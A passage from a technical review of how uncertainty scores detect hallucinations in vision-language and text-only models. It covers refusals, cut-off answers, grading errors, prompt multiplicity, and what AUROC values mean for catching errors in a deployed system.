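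Length seems to matter less for tracking. In the run on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that compared the scores designed for images, the change in answer length had a median HCC of 0.07 with image damage, compared with 0.18 for VAUQ. An increase in length was a weak sign that a particular answer had become wrong, even though answers to poor inputs were often long.

### Refusals

Much of the length effect comes from refusals. Gemma refused to answer for 71% of the poor photographs but only 3% of the clean ones, and a refusal such as "The image is too blurry to read the label" is longer than most answers. After controlling for length, the four models that refused more than 40% of the poor photographs had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.73, while the other five had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.85. If a model refuses far more often on poor photographs than on clean ones, the score may be detecting refusals.

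A developer should compute the AUROC again without the refusals. A refusal is itself an expression of uncertainty, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a score that rises on refusals can fairly be said to measure doubt. But simple software can recognise most refusals from their wording, and a refusal usually contains no false statement to catch, so the score is useful only if it also works on the questions that the model answers.

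Studies also differ in how they grade refusals. Wang and colleagues leave them out when they measure tracking. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detection in text-only models, counts them as hallucinations. Under that rule, a score that only detects refusals can appear to detect false statements. The rule can also make an agreement score look worse, because ten identical refusals get the lowest possible uncertainty but count as wrong.

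Asking for short answers reduces both problems. Wang and colleagues added "Answer with a short phrase." after the VizWiz questions for four models, and refusal rates on poor images fell from 27–71% to 11–43%. On Gemma's poor images, the predictive performance of the best uncertainty score rose from 0.77 to 0.88, while that of answer length alone fell from 0.87 to 0.82. Putting the instruction before the question had almost no effect.

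The short prompt lowered the best score on cross-modal items by 0.06 or 0.07 on all four models, possibly because short answers vary less. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often give identical short answers even at a temperature of 1, which pushes semantic entropy towards zero. The short prompt may also replace some safe refusals with guesses. A developer should therefore run the test with the exact prompt that users will get, and check how many wrong answers the new wording causes.

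### Cut-off answers

If an output limit cuts off a model's answer, the grader may mark it wrong because the important word is missing. A sign of this problem is that more answers hit the limit after the perturbation than before it. In the CLEVR control with deliberately ambiguous questions, the limit cut off 75% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers to ambiguous attribute questions, compared with 6% of its answers to the originals. For relation questions, it cut off 97% of answers to the ambiguous versions and 59% of answers to the originals. The cutoffs may also partly explain why Flash answered only 27% of the original relation questions correctly.

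These cut-off answers strongly affected the tracking results. Flash had 969 correct-to-wrong transitions in the main test, and in 775 of them (80%) the limit had cut off the answer to the altered input. When Wang and colleagues excluded those cases, Flash's median AUROC for the score change fell from 0.66 to 0.50, moving it from the best of the three Gemini models to the worst. The other two barely changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 0.63 to 0.62, and Flash-Lite stayed at 0.55.

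A likely explanation is that damage led Flash to write longer introductions, which used up its output limit and made the sampled answers differ more. The score would then have predicted which answers were cut off. But an AUROC of 0.50 does not prove that the scores fail on Flash, because the 194 remaining transitions are spread over 29 combinations of perturbation and question type, with about seven new errors in each.

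This output limit is separate from the 20-token cap that Wang and colleagues applied when grading. They could remove that cap afterwards by grading the stored answers in full, which gave medians of 0.68 for Flash, 0.62 for Pro and 0.54 for Flash-Lite. Regrading cannot recover text the model never produced, so the output limit affects Flash's 0.68 as well as its 0.66. A developer can avoid this by raising the output limit before the sweep and recording why each answer ended, which the provider's software usually reports.

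### Wrongly graded answers

A grading program can mis-score many answers even when the answer key is exact. Substring matching, which marks an answer right if it contains the text of the key, would put Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on clean counting questions at 12.7%, while a scorer adapted to each question type puts it at 98.7%. The likely cause is a difference in format, since the key "3" does not appear in "There are three spheres". Substring matching can also accept wrong answers. "I cannot tell" would count as a correct "no" because "cannot" contains "no".

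Bad grading can show up as implausibly low accuracy on clean inputs, or as a nearly constant error rate across very different perturbations. In the first version of VLM-UQBench, 11 of 13 perturbations, including heavy blur and a minor shuffle of the question, each turned 2 of GPT-4o-mini's 150 counting answers (1.3%) from right to wrong. The grader had probably accepted only two of the clean answers, so no perturbation could cause more than two new errors.

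How much bad grading matters depends on whether the mistakes are related to the uncertainty score. Suppose that a share a of the items labelled as errors are really right, and a share b of the items labelled as right are really errors. If these mistakes have nothing to do with the score, then

Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) · (true AUROC − 0.5).

With a and b both at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.70 would appear as 0.66. Every AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. a and b would have to add up to 50% for a true AUROC of 0.70 to appear as 0.60, the median that Wang and colleagues found for score changes. Random grading mistakes are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the weak tracking, although Wang and colleagues have not validated their new scorer against human ratings.

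Mistakes related to the score do more harm, as Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove. Their main example is a grader and a score that both depend on answer length. Some studies of text-only models compare an answer with the key using ROUGE-L F1, which combines the share of the answer's words that match the key with the share of the key's words that match the answer. If the key is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", these shares are 1/6 and 1, so

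F1 = 2 · (1/6 · 1) / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29.

With the common threshold of 0.3, this correct answer counts as a hallucination. The sequence probability score also tends to be higher for the long answer than for "Paris" alone, so the evaluation credits the score with detecting an error that does not exist.

Santilli and colleagues tested seven ways of grading answers, using eight types of uncertainty score, four models and four question sets. The choice of grading method changed which score came out best. Answer length did about as well as real uncertainty scores when the grading method compared words or used general measures of text similarity, but it came last when a language model judged whether the answer was right. Language model judges also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. But if the same model judges the answers and computes the uncertainty score, its mistakes can affect both.

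*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the grading method can change an uncertainty score's measured performance. On questions from Google searches answered by a small Mistral model, perplexity separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.852 under ROUGE grading but 0.584 under a language-model judge. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. When the researchers repeated the sentences of Mistral's answers four times, perplexity's AUROC under ROUGE grading rose from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

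They also compared both graders with human labels on 200 of Mistral's answers. Agreement beyond chance was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE. But they chose the sample to include many cases where the two graders disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

The two studies differ on how well answer length predicts errors when a language model judges the answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.71 on Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.73 and above perplexity's 0.64. The studies use different models and prompts, but the treatment of refusals may also contribute to the gap. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, and refusals are often longer than the short answers its questions call for, which would make length a better predictor of the hallucination label.

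Dividing an uncertainty score by answer length doesn't reliably remove its dependence on length. Perplexity is an average over tokens, yet in *The Illusion of Progress* its correlation with answer length was 0.84 on Llama and −0.42 on Mistral. A developer therefore can't assume that a normalised score is free of length bias, or predict the direction of the bias.

Test sets can contain other shortcuts. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that a simple measure of text similarity detected hallucinations almost perfectly on widely used test sets, without any information from inside the model. They then compared 22 detection methods on 12 open models under conditions designed to remove such shortcuts. Most established methods performed near chance, and only two classifiers, both trained on the models' internal states, consistently did better. A baseline with no access to the model's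 uncertainty is therefore worth running on any new test set, because a high AUROC for that baseline shows that the set contains a shortcut.

### Sampling software

A score's AUROC can also change because different software sampled the answers, as the rerun of Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed. To check for this, a developer can run the same model twice with one program and once with another. If the AUROC differs more between the programs than between the two runs of the same program, random variation is not the main cause.

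Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the rerun. LUQ's AUROC on cross-modal items was almost the same in two draws with the new code (0.700 and 0.705), so chance does not explain its rise from the original result. On poor images, LUQ rose from 0.61 to 0.77 and DegMat from 0.73 to 0.83, while lexical similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.79. Shifts of up to 0.17 are larger than most of the gaps between scores, so a ranking that combines results from different programs may mostly reflect differences between the programs.

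Other settings can change the results as much. In a separate run on the same model, with answers of up to 128 tokens, sequence probability detected poor images with an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.84. Temperature also affects token-based scores. According to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, a low temperature concentrates almost all the probability on one token at each step, so entropy is near zero even when the model is uncertain. To address this, the paper tests generating the answer at a temperature of 0.1 and computing the entropy in an extra pass at 1.0.

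### The first and revised versions of VLM-UQBench

Two main findings of VLM-UQBench changed in the revision. In the first version, Wang and colleagues tested Kosmos-2, LLaVA, a Qwen model and GPT-4o-mini. They concluded that poor images were the hardest source of uncertainty to detect, and that perturbations caused the most errors on attribute and existence questions. In the revision, cross-modal items were the hardest for most models, and image damage caused the most errors on counting and attribute questions.

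The Qwen model helps separate the causes because it appears to be the same in both versions of the paper. The first version calls it "Qwen-VL", but its detection AUROCs are within 0.01 of those for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the revision for all four agreement scores, and the revision states that this model's answers come from the original runs. Differences in its results between the two versions are therefore probably due to grading and the choice of items. Those two factors alone cannot explain the differences between Qwen and the newer models.

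The newer models probably account for much of the change in which source is hardest to detect. On most of them, semantic entropy scores lowest on cross-modal items, as it already did on Qwen in the first version (0.81, against 0.85 for poor images). Better grading cannot have caused the change, because the detection test does not grade answers.

The original conclusion was also weaker than it sounded. Averaging all the scores in the first version's results gives these AUROCs:

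| Model | Poor images | Cross-modal |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.62 | 0.66 |

By this measure, poor images were harder than cross-modal items only on GPT-4o-mini. The first conclusion was therefore broader than the data supported, which explains part of the apparent reversal.

Grading made a large difference to the results for question types. The next table gives the percentage of answers that went from right to wrong, averaged over the same eight kinds of image damage. The last column averages the medians of the seven models in the revised version.

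| Question type | Qwen, first version | Qwen, revised | Seven models, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 33.5 | 28.7 | 27.3 |
| Existence | 26.5 | 28.1 | 18.4 |
| Counting | 10.7 | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| Relation | 15.1 | 14.3 | 12.5 |

Better grading almost certainly explains why counting went from the least affected question type to the most affected, since the model was the same and all 150 counting questions stayed in the test. In the first version, no perturbation turned more than 12.7% of Qwen's counting answers from right to wrong, and four perturbations reached exactly that rate. Substring matching gives the same 12.7% as Qwen's accuracy on the unperturbed questions, which suggests that Wang and colleagues originally graded the answers that way. That accuracy would have capped the rate, because a perturbation can only turn an answer wrong if the grader first marked it right.

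Existence questions fell in the ranking for a different reason. Their rate on Qwen hardly changed between versions, but most of the newer models lost fewer answers on them, so the fall in ranking probably comes from the models tested.

The rate for attribute questions on Qwen fell mainly because the rate under blur dropped from 64.7% to 26.0%, while most other rates moved by only a few points. The revised version doesn't count refusals as wrong answers. If the first version did, that would explain the drop, since a model is especially likely to refuse when an image is badly blurred. The audit of the answer key also removed 23 of the 150 attribute questions, but that would have affected the other perturbations too.

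Subjective rewrites raised the scores most reliably among the question edits, cross-modal edits raised them least, and rising scores were only weakly linked to new errors. These findings held when the models and grading changed, so they are more reliable than the ranking of sources or question types.

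## Running the test on text-only language models

A researcher can run a perturbation sweep on a text-only model with the same scores and formulas. Instead of blurring a picture, the researcher rewords the question, adds typos, reorders the examples or answer options in the prompt, puts earlier conversation before the question, or changes the instructions. The correct answer usually depends on facts the model learned in training, which none of these edits remove.

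Rewording a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" removes no information, whereas blurring an image removes evidence and so causes new errors. A model that has learned the right answer should give it however the question is worded, and one that has learned "Sydney" will probably get every version wrong. Correct-to-wrong transitions in text therefore mostly reveal sensitivity to wording, and many hallucinations are present before the sweep starts. The main exception is a model that answers from a supplied document, which a researcher can cut or garble much like an image.

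### A stable falsehood and a wavering truth

Two questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, show how this affects the test. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct both questions many times, changing only the order of the worked examples in the prompt. When asked who was the first person in the U.S. civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, the model consistently chose Rosa Parks. The correct answer is Claudette Colvin, who had refused nine months earlier. The model switched between answers when asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life.

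Suppose a researcher now draws ten answers to each question and to each of two paraphrases of it, and that the greedy answer matches the majority. The counts below are made up.

| | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus seat, answers | 10 Parks | 10 Parks | 10 Parks |
| Bus seat, semantic entropy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race, answers | 9 hare, 1 tortoise | 6 hare, 4 tortoise | 4 hare, 6 tortoise |
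| Race, semantic entropy | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The answer about the bus seat is wrong from the start, so it can never become a correct-to-wrong transition. URR counts it as a tie. The version of HCC that keeps initially wrong items records no new error and no rise in the score, which is the desired pattern. Stable falsehoods can therefore make a score look better. Adding ten of them, each with a score change of zero, to the ten items in the earlier HCC example raises HCC from 0.34 to 0.47 and the AUROC of the change from 0.71 to 0.73, although the score has missed ten more false answers. Leaving out initially wrong items removes this distortion, but then the test ignores stable falsehoods. To test the score on them, the researcher has to compute the AUROC for wrong against right answers on the unaltered questions, where a false answer with an entropy of zero lowers the AUROC the most.

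The race question causes a different problem. The entropy rises by 0.35 under both paraphrases because it depends on the sizes of the groups and not on which group is correct. That rise counts against the score under the first paraphrase, where the answer is still right, and in its favour under the second, where the answer is wrong. With one paraphrase per question, the result therefore depends partly on which answer happens to get the majority. A researcher can reduce this effect of chance by using about ten paraphrases per question and comparing the average score with the share of paraphrases that the model gets wrong.

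### How often answers change with the prompt

Ganesh and colleagues call this instability prompt multiplicity: equivalent prompts give a model similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They measure it for a whole benchmark with a quantity called ambiguity, which has nothing to do with whether the questions are ambiguous:

Ambiguity = (questions whose answer differs between at least two prompts) / (all questions)

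For a single question they use self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer:

Self-consistency = Σ π_k²

Here π_k is the share of prompts under which the model chose option k. If nine of ten paraphrases lead to the same answer, self-consistency is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If eight do and the other two agree with each other, it is 0.68. Ganesh and colleagues call a question stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8, which allows one deviation in ten.

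The test covered 16 open models on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives accuracy, then ambiguity, for two of the models on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What changed in the prompt | Versions | Llama 2 13B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Order of six worked examples | 50 | 33% / 22% | 39% / 17% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | Automatic paraphrase | 10 | 50% / 47% | 48% / 42% |
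| Med-HALT (medicine) | Order of the answer options | 20 | 35% / 61% | 35% / 31% |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | Choice of 16 worked examples | 50 | 64% / 45% | 82% / 34% |
| TrueFalse (true or false claims) | Choice of 16 worked examples | 50 | 87% / 27% | 93% / 13% |

The two models had the same accuracy on Med-HALT, and the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across prompts was less than half a percentage point. Yet Llama 2 changed its answer on twice as many questions as the other model, a difference that an evaluation reporting only accuracy would miss.

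Ambiguity covers any change of answer, not only changes from right to wrong. On Med-HALT, this includes changes from one wrong option to another. FEVER and TrueFalse have only two options, so every change there is a switch between right and wrong. On these two benchmarks, 13% to 45% of the two Llama models' answers switched at least once.

The more prompts a question is tested with, the more likely its answer is to change at least once. If each prompt had an independent 2% chance of producing a different answer, 18% of questions would change over ten prompts and 64% over 50. The benchmarks in the table are therefore not directly comparable, and TruthfulQA, which had low ambiguity over 50 versions, is more stable than it looks. Some of the changes on Med-HALT may come from a bias toward certain positions in the list of options. Ganesh and colleagues did not check whether the automatic paraphrases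 of Wiki-FACTOR kept their meaning.

The errors also differ between benchmarks. Most errors on TruthfulQA are stable, which fits its questions about popular myths. On Med-HALT, a much larger share appear or disappear when the prompt changes, and numerical questions are a typical example. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave one, two, three or four as the number of lobes it takes to form a permanent tooth, depending on the order of the options.

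### Consistency and correctness

An uncertainty score that measures instability should detect errors more easily on Med-HALT than on TruthfulQA. Ganesh and colleagues tested four scores: perplexity, the entropy over the answer options, a measure based on the model's internal states, and the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. For each of the 16 models, they averaged each score separately for right and wrong answers, and again for stable and unstable answers. They then tested whether the averages in each pair differed systematically.

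The scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, and between right and wrong answers in 6, none of them on TruthfulQA. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the scores detect consistency and not correctness. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, since half of the tests for correctness were also significant. The test also compares averages across models, several of which belong to the same family, and does not measure how well a score separates individual answers. Still, the TruthfulQA results are what one would expect if the scores cannot detect wrong answers that are stable.

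A model can be very consistent without being accurate. Bloom 7.1B changed its answer on only 0.6% of the FEVER claims, but its accuracy was 50%. It probably gave the same verdict on nearly every claim.

The share of stable errors largely determines what AUROC a score can reach. If a share f of the errors is stable,

AUROC = f · AUROC(stable errors) + (1 − f) · AUROC(other errors).

On science questions, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.46 on repeated errors and 0.88 on the rest. With those values, the overall AUROC would be 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were repeated, 0.67 if half were, and 0.57 if three quarters were. Semantic entropy could therefore look good on one benchmark and nearly useless on another, even with the same model.

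An error that persists when a model is resampled may disappear when the question is reworded, which is the idea behind SPUQ. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used this difference to classify errors in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They put each question to a model in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. If any version produced the right answer, they called the original error a semantic illusion. If none did and no response expressed uncertainty, they called it a confabulation. If none did but at least one response expressed uncertainty, they did not count the error as a hallucination. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, a wrong answer that changes from run to run.

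Counting a question as a semantic illusion when just one of its 30 paraphrases gets a right answer is a generous standard. For the median semantic illusion, only about five paraphrases produced a right answer on a Gemma model and four on a Llama model, and some of those could be lucky guesses. Adding more paraphrases can move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion but never back, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. The labels are still fairly stable. Labels from about ten paraphrases had an agreement of roughly 0.8 with those from all 30, after correcting for chance, so ten is a sensible number for a developer to use.

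Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models. The detectors gave higher scores to answers that expressed doubt than to either kind of confident error, a problem that refusals on blurred photographs also cause. Confabulations were the hardest errors to detect. Signals from inside the model detected them better than signals from its output, which matches Tan and colleagues' results for classifiers trained on internal states.

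### Four kinds of hallucination without perturbation

Because paraphrasing leaves stable falsehoods in place, a text-only test also needs results on unaltered questions. Agnimo and colleagues provide the broadest set, with four tasks that define a hallucination in different ways:

- **RAGTruth:** the model summarises or answers from a supplied text, and people marked every passage that the text contradicts or does not support.
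- **PreciseWikiQA:** the model answers short factual questions from memory.
- **LongWiki:** the model writes a long answer from memory, and another model checks each claim against Wikipedia.
- **NonExistentRefusal:** the question is about something invented, and any answer that accepts the premise counts as an error.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over three models from 2023 (Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2). Claim-conditioned probability is a variant of sequence probability that accounts for whether the alternative tokens would have changed the claim's meaning.

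| Score | RAGTruth | PreciseWikiQA | LongWiki | NonExistentRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| LUQ | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

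Agreement scores work reasonably well on short factual answers but fall below chance on RAGTruth. One likely reason is that long answers rarely mean exactly the same thing, so almost every sample forms its own group. Semantic entropy then reduces to ordinary entropy, which is consistent with both having an average AUROC of 0.42.

On RAGTruth, the number of tokens in the answer did better than any other score in the table. With Llama 2 13B its AUROC was 0.75, the highest of any score on that model. An answer counts as an error if it contains a single unsupported passage, so a longer answer has more chances to be one. The hallucination rate for Llama 2 13B rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% in the longest fifth. Within groups of answers of similar length, the number of tokens predicted hallucinations only slightly better than chance, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57.

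Length also seems to explain part of sequence probability's AUROC of 0.64, since perplexity, its length-corrected version, scored only 0.44. Within the length groups, sequence probability fell to chance or below on both Llama models. Its AUROC stayed at 0.64 or higher on Mistral, so it measured something besides length there.

The type of hallucination made a moderate difference. On RAGTruth, the best score for each model reached 0.68 to 0.75 on answers that contradicted the text and 0.58 to 0.68 on answers that added unsupported information. Scores that did well on one type mostly did well on the other. But when Agnimo and colleagues ranked answers by how much of each answer was hallucinated, instead of whether any of it was, none of the five scores best at filtering out contradictions were among the five best at filtering out unsupported additions.

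Some of the labels are debatable. LongWiki scores answers on both accuracy and progress toward a quota of 32 supported claims, so an answer with ten true claims and no false ones gets 0.476, below the 0.5 cutoff, and is labeled an error. On NonExistentRefusal, the number of tokens in the answer predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.87 for Llama 2 13B, probably because a refusal is shorter than an invented description.

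The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed much more between tasks than between models. Agnimo and colleagues measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Agreement averaged 0.09 to 0.13 between tasks on the same model, and 0.30 to 0.71 between models on the same task. Developers should therefore trust a published ranking only if it comes from a task similar to their own, though the model can be different.

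### Typos, earlier conversation and instructions

A score that separates wrong from right answers on clean questions may stop doing so when users make typos. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues tested 19 scores for this in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), using Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems. They changed one or two characters in the question, put three earlier questions and answers before it, or told the model to sound sure of itself (the instruction for Llama began "Be confident in your responses").

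Each uncertainty score was judged by how much accuracy improves when a developer rejects the answers with the highest uncertainty, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 is perfect. Typos barely affected the performance of most scores. Earlier conversation also did little harm, except to a score based on attention. On mathematics problems, similar earlier questions improved GPT-4o-mini's token-probability scores. The instruction to be confident did the most harm, especially to GPT-4o-mini's token-probability scores. Agreement scores were less affected, perhaps because a confident tone changes an answer's wording more than its content.

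Bakman and colleagues tested whether a score still ranks answers well after the edit. This differs from what URR and HCC measure, and it doesn't show whether the score rises on the items that the edit harmed. A score that never changed would pass their test if it ranked the answers to the unedited inputs well and few answers changed. Their typos were also milder than those in VLM-UQBench, where the stronger setting replaced about 15% of the letters.

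They also found that a threshold set on one kind of question may not suit another. When they set the threshold on other trivia questions, the share of wrong trivia answers that semantic entropy caught on Llama differed from the target by 3.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7.3 points when they set it on mathematics problems. For P(True), the difference grew from 3.5 to 25.5 points.

Systems that look up documents before answering need an extra control, because a paraphrase can change which documents they retrieve. Ganesh and colleagues paraphrased each Wiki-FACTOR prompt ten times and searched Wikipedia with each version. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the search returned different documents for 73% of questions with unstable answers and 27% of questions with stable, correct answers. In one case, the model consistently gave the wrong year for a bar owner's retirement without retrieval.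 With retrieval, it gave the right year only for paraphrases that brought up the right document, and self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45. An uncertainty score based on agreement across those paraphrases would rise even though the answers had improved. Repeating the test with the original documents held fixed would show whether the model or the search caused the change.

### Rewriting ambiguous questions

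A researcher can also edit a question to make it clearer and see whether the uncertainty disappears. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method for this. A model writes several clarifications of the question, each of which settles the ambiguity in a different way, and the software computes the distribution of answers to each clarified version. The total uncertainty then splits into two parts:

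Entropy of the pooled answers = disagreement between the versions + average entropy within a version

The disagreement estimates how much of the uncertainty comes from the question, and the average entropy estimates how much comes from the model. For example, the question about when the first Harry Potter film came out might have two clarifications that name different countries. If the model puts all its probability on one date for one country and on another date for the other, the pooled entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and all of it is disagreement. If the model splits its probability equally between those two dates for each country, the pooled entropy is also 0.69, but all of it is average entropy.

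The split assumes that aleatoric uncertainty comes only from ambiguity in the question, and it depends on the clarifications covering the readings that users have in mind. The paper acknowledges that the second part of the split departs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty. For the question about the bus seat, both parts would be zero.

### Changes in the answer as a sign of error

The text-only work closest to a tracking test removes words from the question. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied questions that offer two candidate answers. In their example, the model must say whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart recorded for Warner Bros. Records but did not play with the All-Stars. The model picks Clapton, who did play with the All-Stars, possibly because it associates the record label more strongly with him than with Stewart.

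Tong and colleagues neutralised single keywords and measured how far the model's preference between the candidate answers shifted. The average size of the shift was 0.45 when the original answer was wrong and 0.50 when it was right, so a large shift did not indicate an error. Removing the most influential word often switched the model from a wrong answer to the right one, whereas a model that had started with the right answer tended to become undecided. A detector that uses this difference reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the ScientistQA dataset.

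That figure covers only questions for which the model knew the relevant facts, so it leaves out errors like the one about Rosa Parks. The method also needs two candidate answers and access to the model's probabilities. Tong and colleagues recommend using perturbation to detect errors caused by a misleading association, uncertainty scores for those caused by unstable reasoning, and outside evidence for those caused by something false the model has learned.

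*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) alters the numerical representation of the text instead of its words. In a handful of worked mathematics answers, uncertainty peaked higher at a few tokens when the answer contained a reasoning error, but the method sometimes flagged correct steps.

### Text and image results compared

P(True) was unreliable on images and near or below chance on all four of Agnimo and colleagues' tasks. PMI was among the worst scores in both settings. However, Agnimo and colleagues used the same software library as Wang and colleagues, so their PMI result may reflect the same shortcut in the calculation. Mild typos had little effect in text, and even the stronger typos in VLM-UQBench caused fewer new errors than most kinds of image damage.

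Weak results seem to have different causes on text and on images, however. Repeated false answers are a serious limit on text, at least for questions likely to elicit them, but they did not seem to be the main problem on the CLEVR scenes. The difference makes sense because a model can learn a popular myth from its training data, whereas there is no popular wrong answer to learn about the number of cubes in a random scene. Photographs of familiar things probably fall in between, since a model may answer from what such pictures usually show.

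None of these text-only studies computes URR or HCC, so they offer no figure to compare with the median AUROC of 0.60 for score changes on CLEVR. A developer could produce one by running about ten checked paraphrases of each question, grading every answer, and computing the AUROC of the score change on the questions that the model first answered correctly. The same run would show how many of the initial errors persist across all the paraphrases.

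## Deciding whether a score can guard a deployed system

A deployed system has to turn each uncertainty score into a decision, usually by flagging every answer that scores above a threshold, as Kang and colleagues describe. A wrong answer below the threshold is a missed hallucination, and a correct answer above it is a false alarm.

### From AUROC to missed errors

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and its score has an AUROC of 0.69, the median for the score level on the damaged CLEVR scenes. If the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed with the same spread, their averages are 0.70 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 10% of the right answers (80 of 800) is 1.28 standard deviations above the average score for right answers and 0.58 above the average for wrong ones. It therefore flags only 28% of the wrong answers, or about 56 of 200.

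| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 56 | 144 |
| Right answers | 80 | 720 |

Of the 864 answers let through, 144 are wrong, an error rate of about 17%, compared with 20% without the score. More than half of the flagged answers are right. With an AUROC of 0.85 and the same false-alarm rate, the system would catch 115 errors and miss 85, and the error rate would fall to 11%.

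A developer can vary the threshold and plot the error rate against the share of questions answered. The table lists points on that curve under the same assumptions.

| Questions answered | Error rate, AUROC 0.69 | Error rate, AUROC 0.85 | Error rate, perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 17% | 14% | 11% |
| 80% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| 20% | 8% | 2% | 0% |

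To bring its error rate down to 5%, the system could answer only about 6% of questions if its uncertainty score had an AUROC of 0.69, but 54% if the AUROC were 0.85.

Farquhar and colleagues plot the same curve with accuracy in place of the error rate and call the area under it AURAC. Which of two scores gives higher accuracy can depend on the share of answers rejected. In their test on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4, discrete semantic entropy gave higher accuracy until they rejected about 20% of the claims, and a version of P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy beyond that. A developer should therefore compare scores at the share of questions the system is meant to answer.

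The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed hallucination is k times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should flag an answer when its probability of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + k). With an AUROC of 0.69 and equally harmful mistakes, the best threshold catches only 10 of the 200 errors and raises 8 false alarms, so the score is almost useless. If a missed hallucination is five times as harmful, the best threshold catches about 150 errors but also flags 390 right answers. The total harm equals that of 642 false alarms, compared with 1,000 if the system flags nothing and 800 if it flags everything.

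These counts assume normal distributions, so a developer should replace them with counts from real answers. Those answers should exclude refusals and be separate from the ones used to choose the threshold. A catch rate of 28% has a margin of error of about six percentage points when measured on 200 wrong answers, and about 20 points when measured on 20.

### Errors made with high confidence

Lowering the threshold catches more errors only if those errors have at least moderately high scores. Semantic entropy is meant to detect only arbitrary errors. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these are nonetheless a major category, because semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds too.

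Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions whose answers the model knew. They first selected trivia and search-engine questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, one with greedy decoding and five with sampling. They then put an irrelevant introduction before each question, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept the questions that the model now got wrong. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

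Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were on the confident side of the threshold. *HACK* (2025), a follow-up, reports 9% to 43%. Any imperfect score leaves some errors on the confident side, so these shares alone do not show that confident errors are a separate type. In the normal model above, the best such threshold would miss 36% of errors at an AUROC of 0.69 and 23% at 0.85.

Stronger evidence that confident errors tend to recur on particular questions comes from repeating the test with a different introduction, a dialogue between two students. On Mistral 7B's trivia answers, with token probability as the measure, 28% of the questions that produced a confident error under either introduction did so under both. Randomly chosen sets of hallucinations of the same size overlapped by only 5%. It is less clear how common these errors are in normal use, because the dialogue contained deliberate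 mistakes and told the model that guessing was better than not answering.

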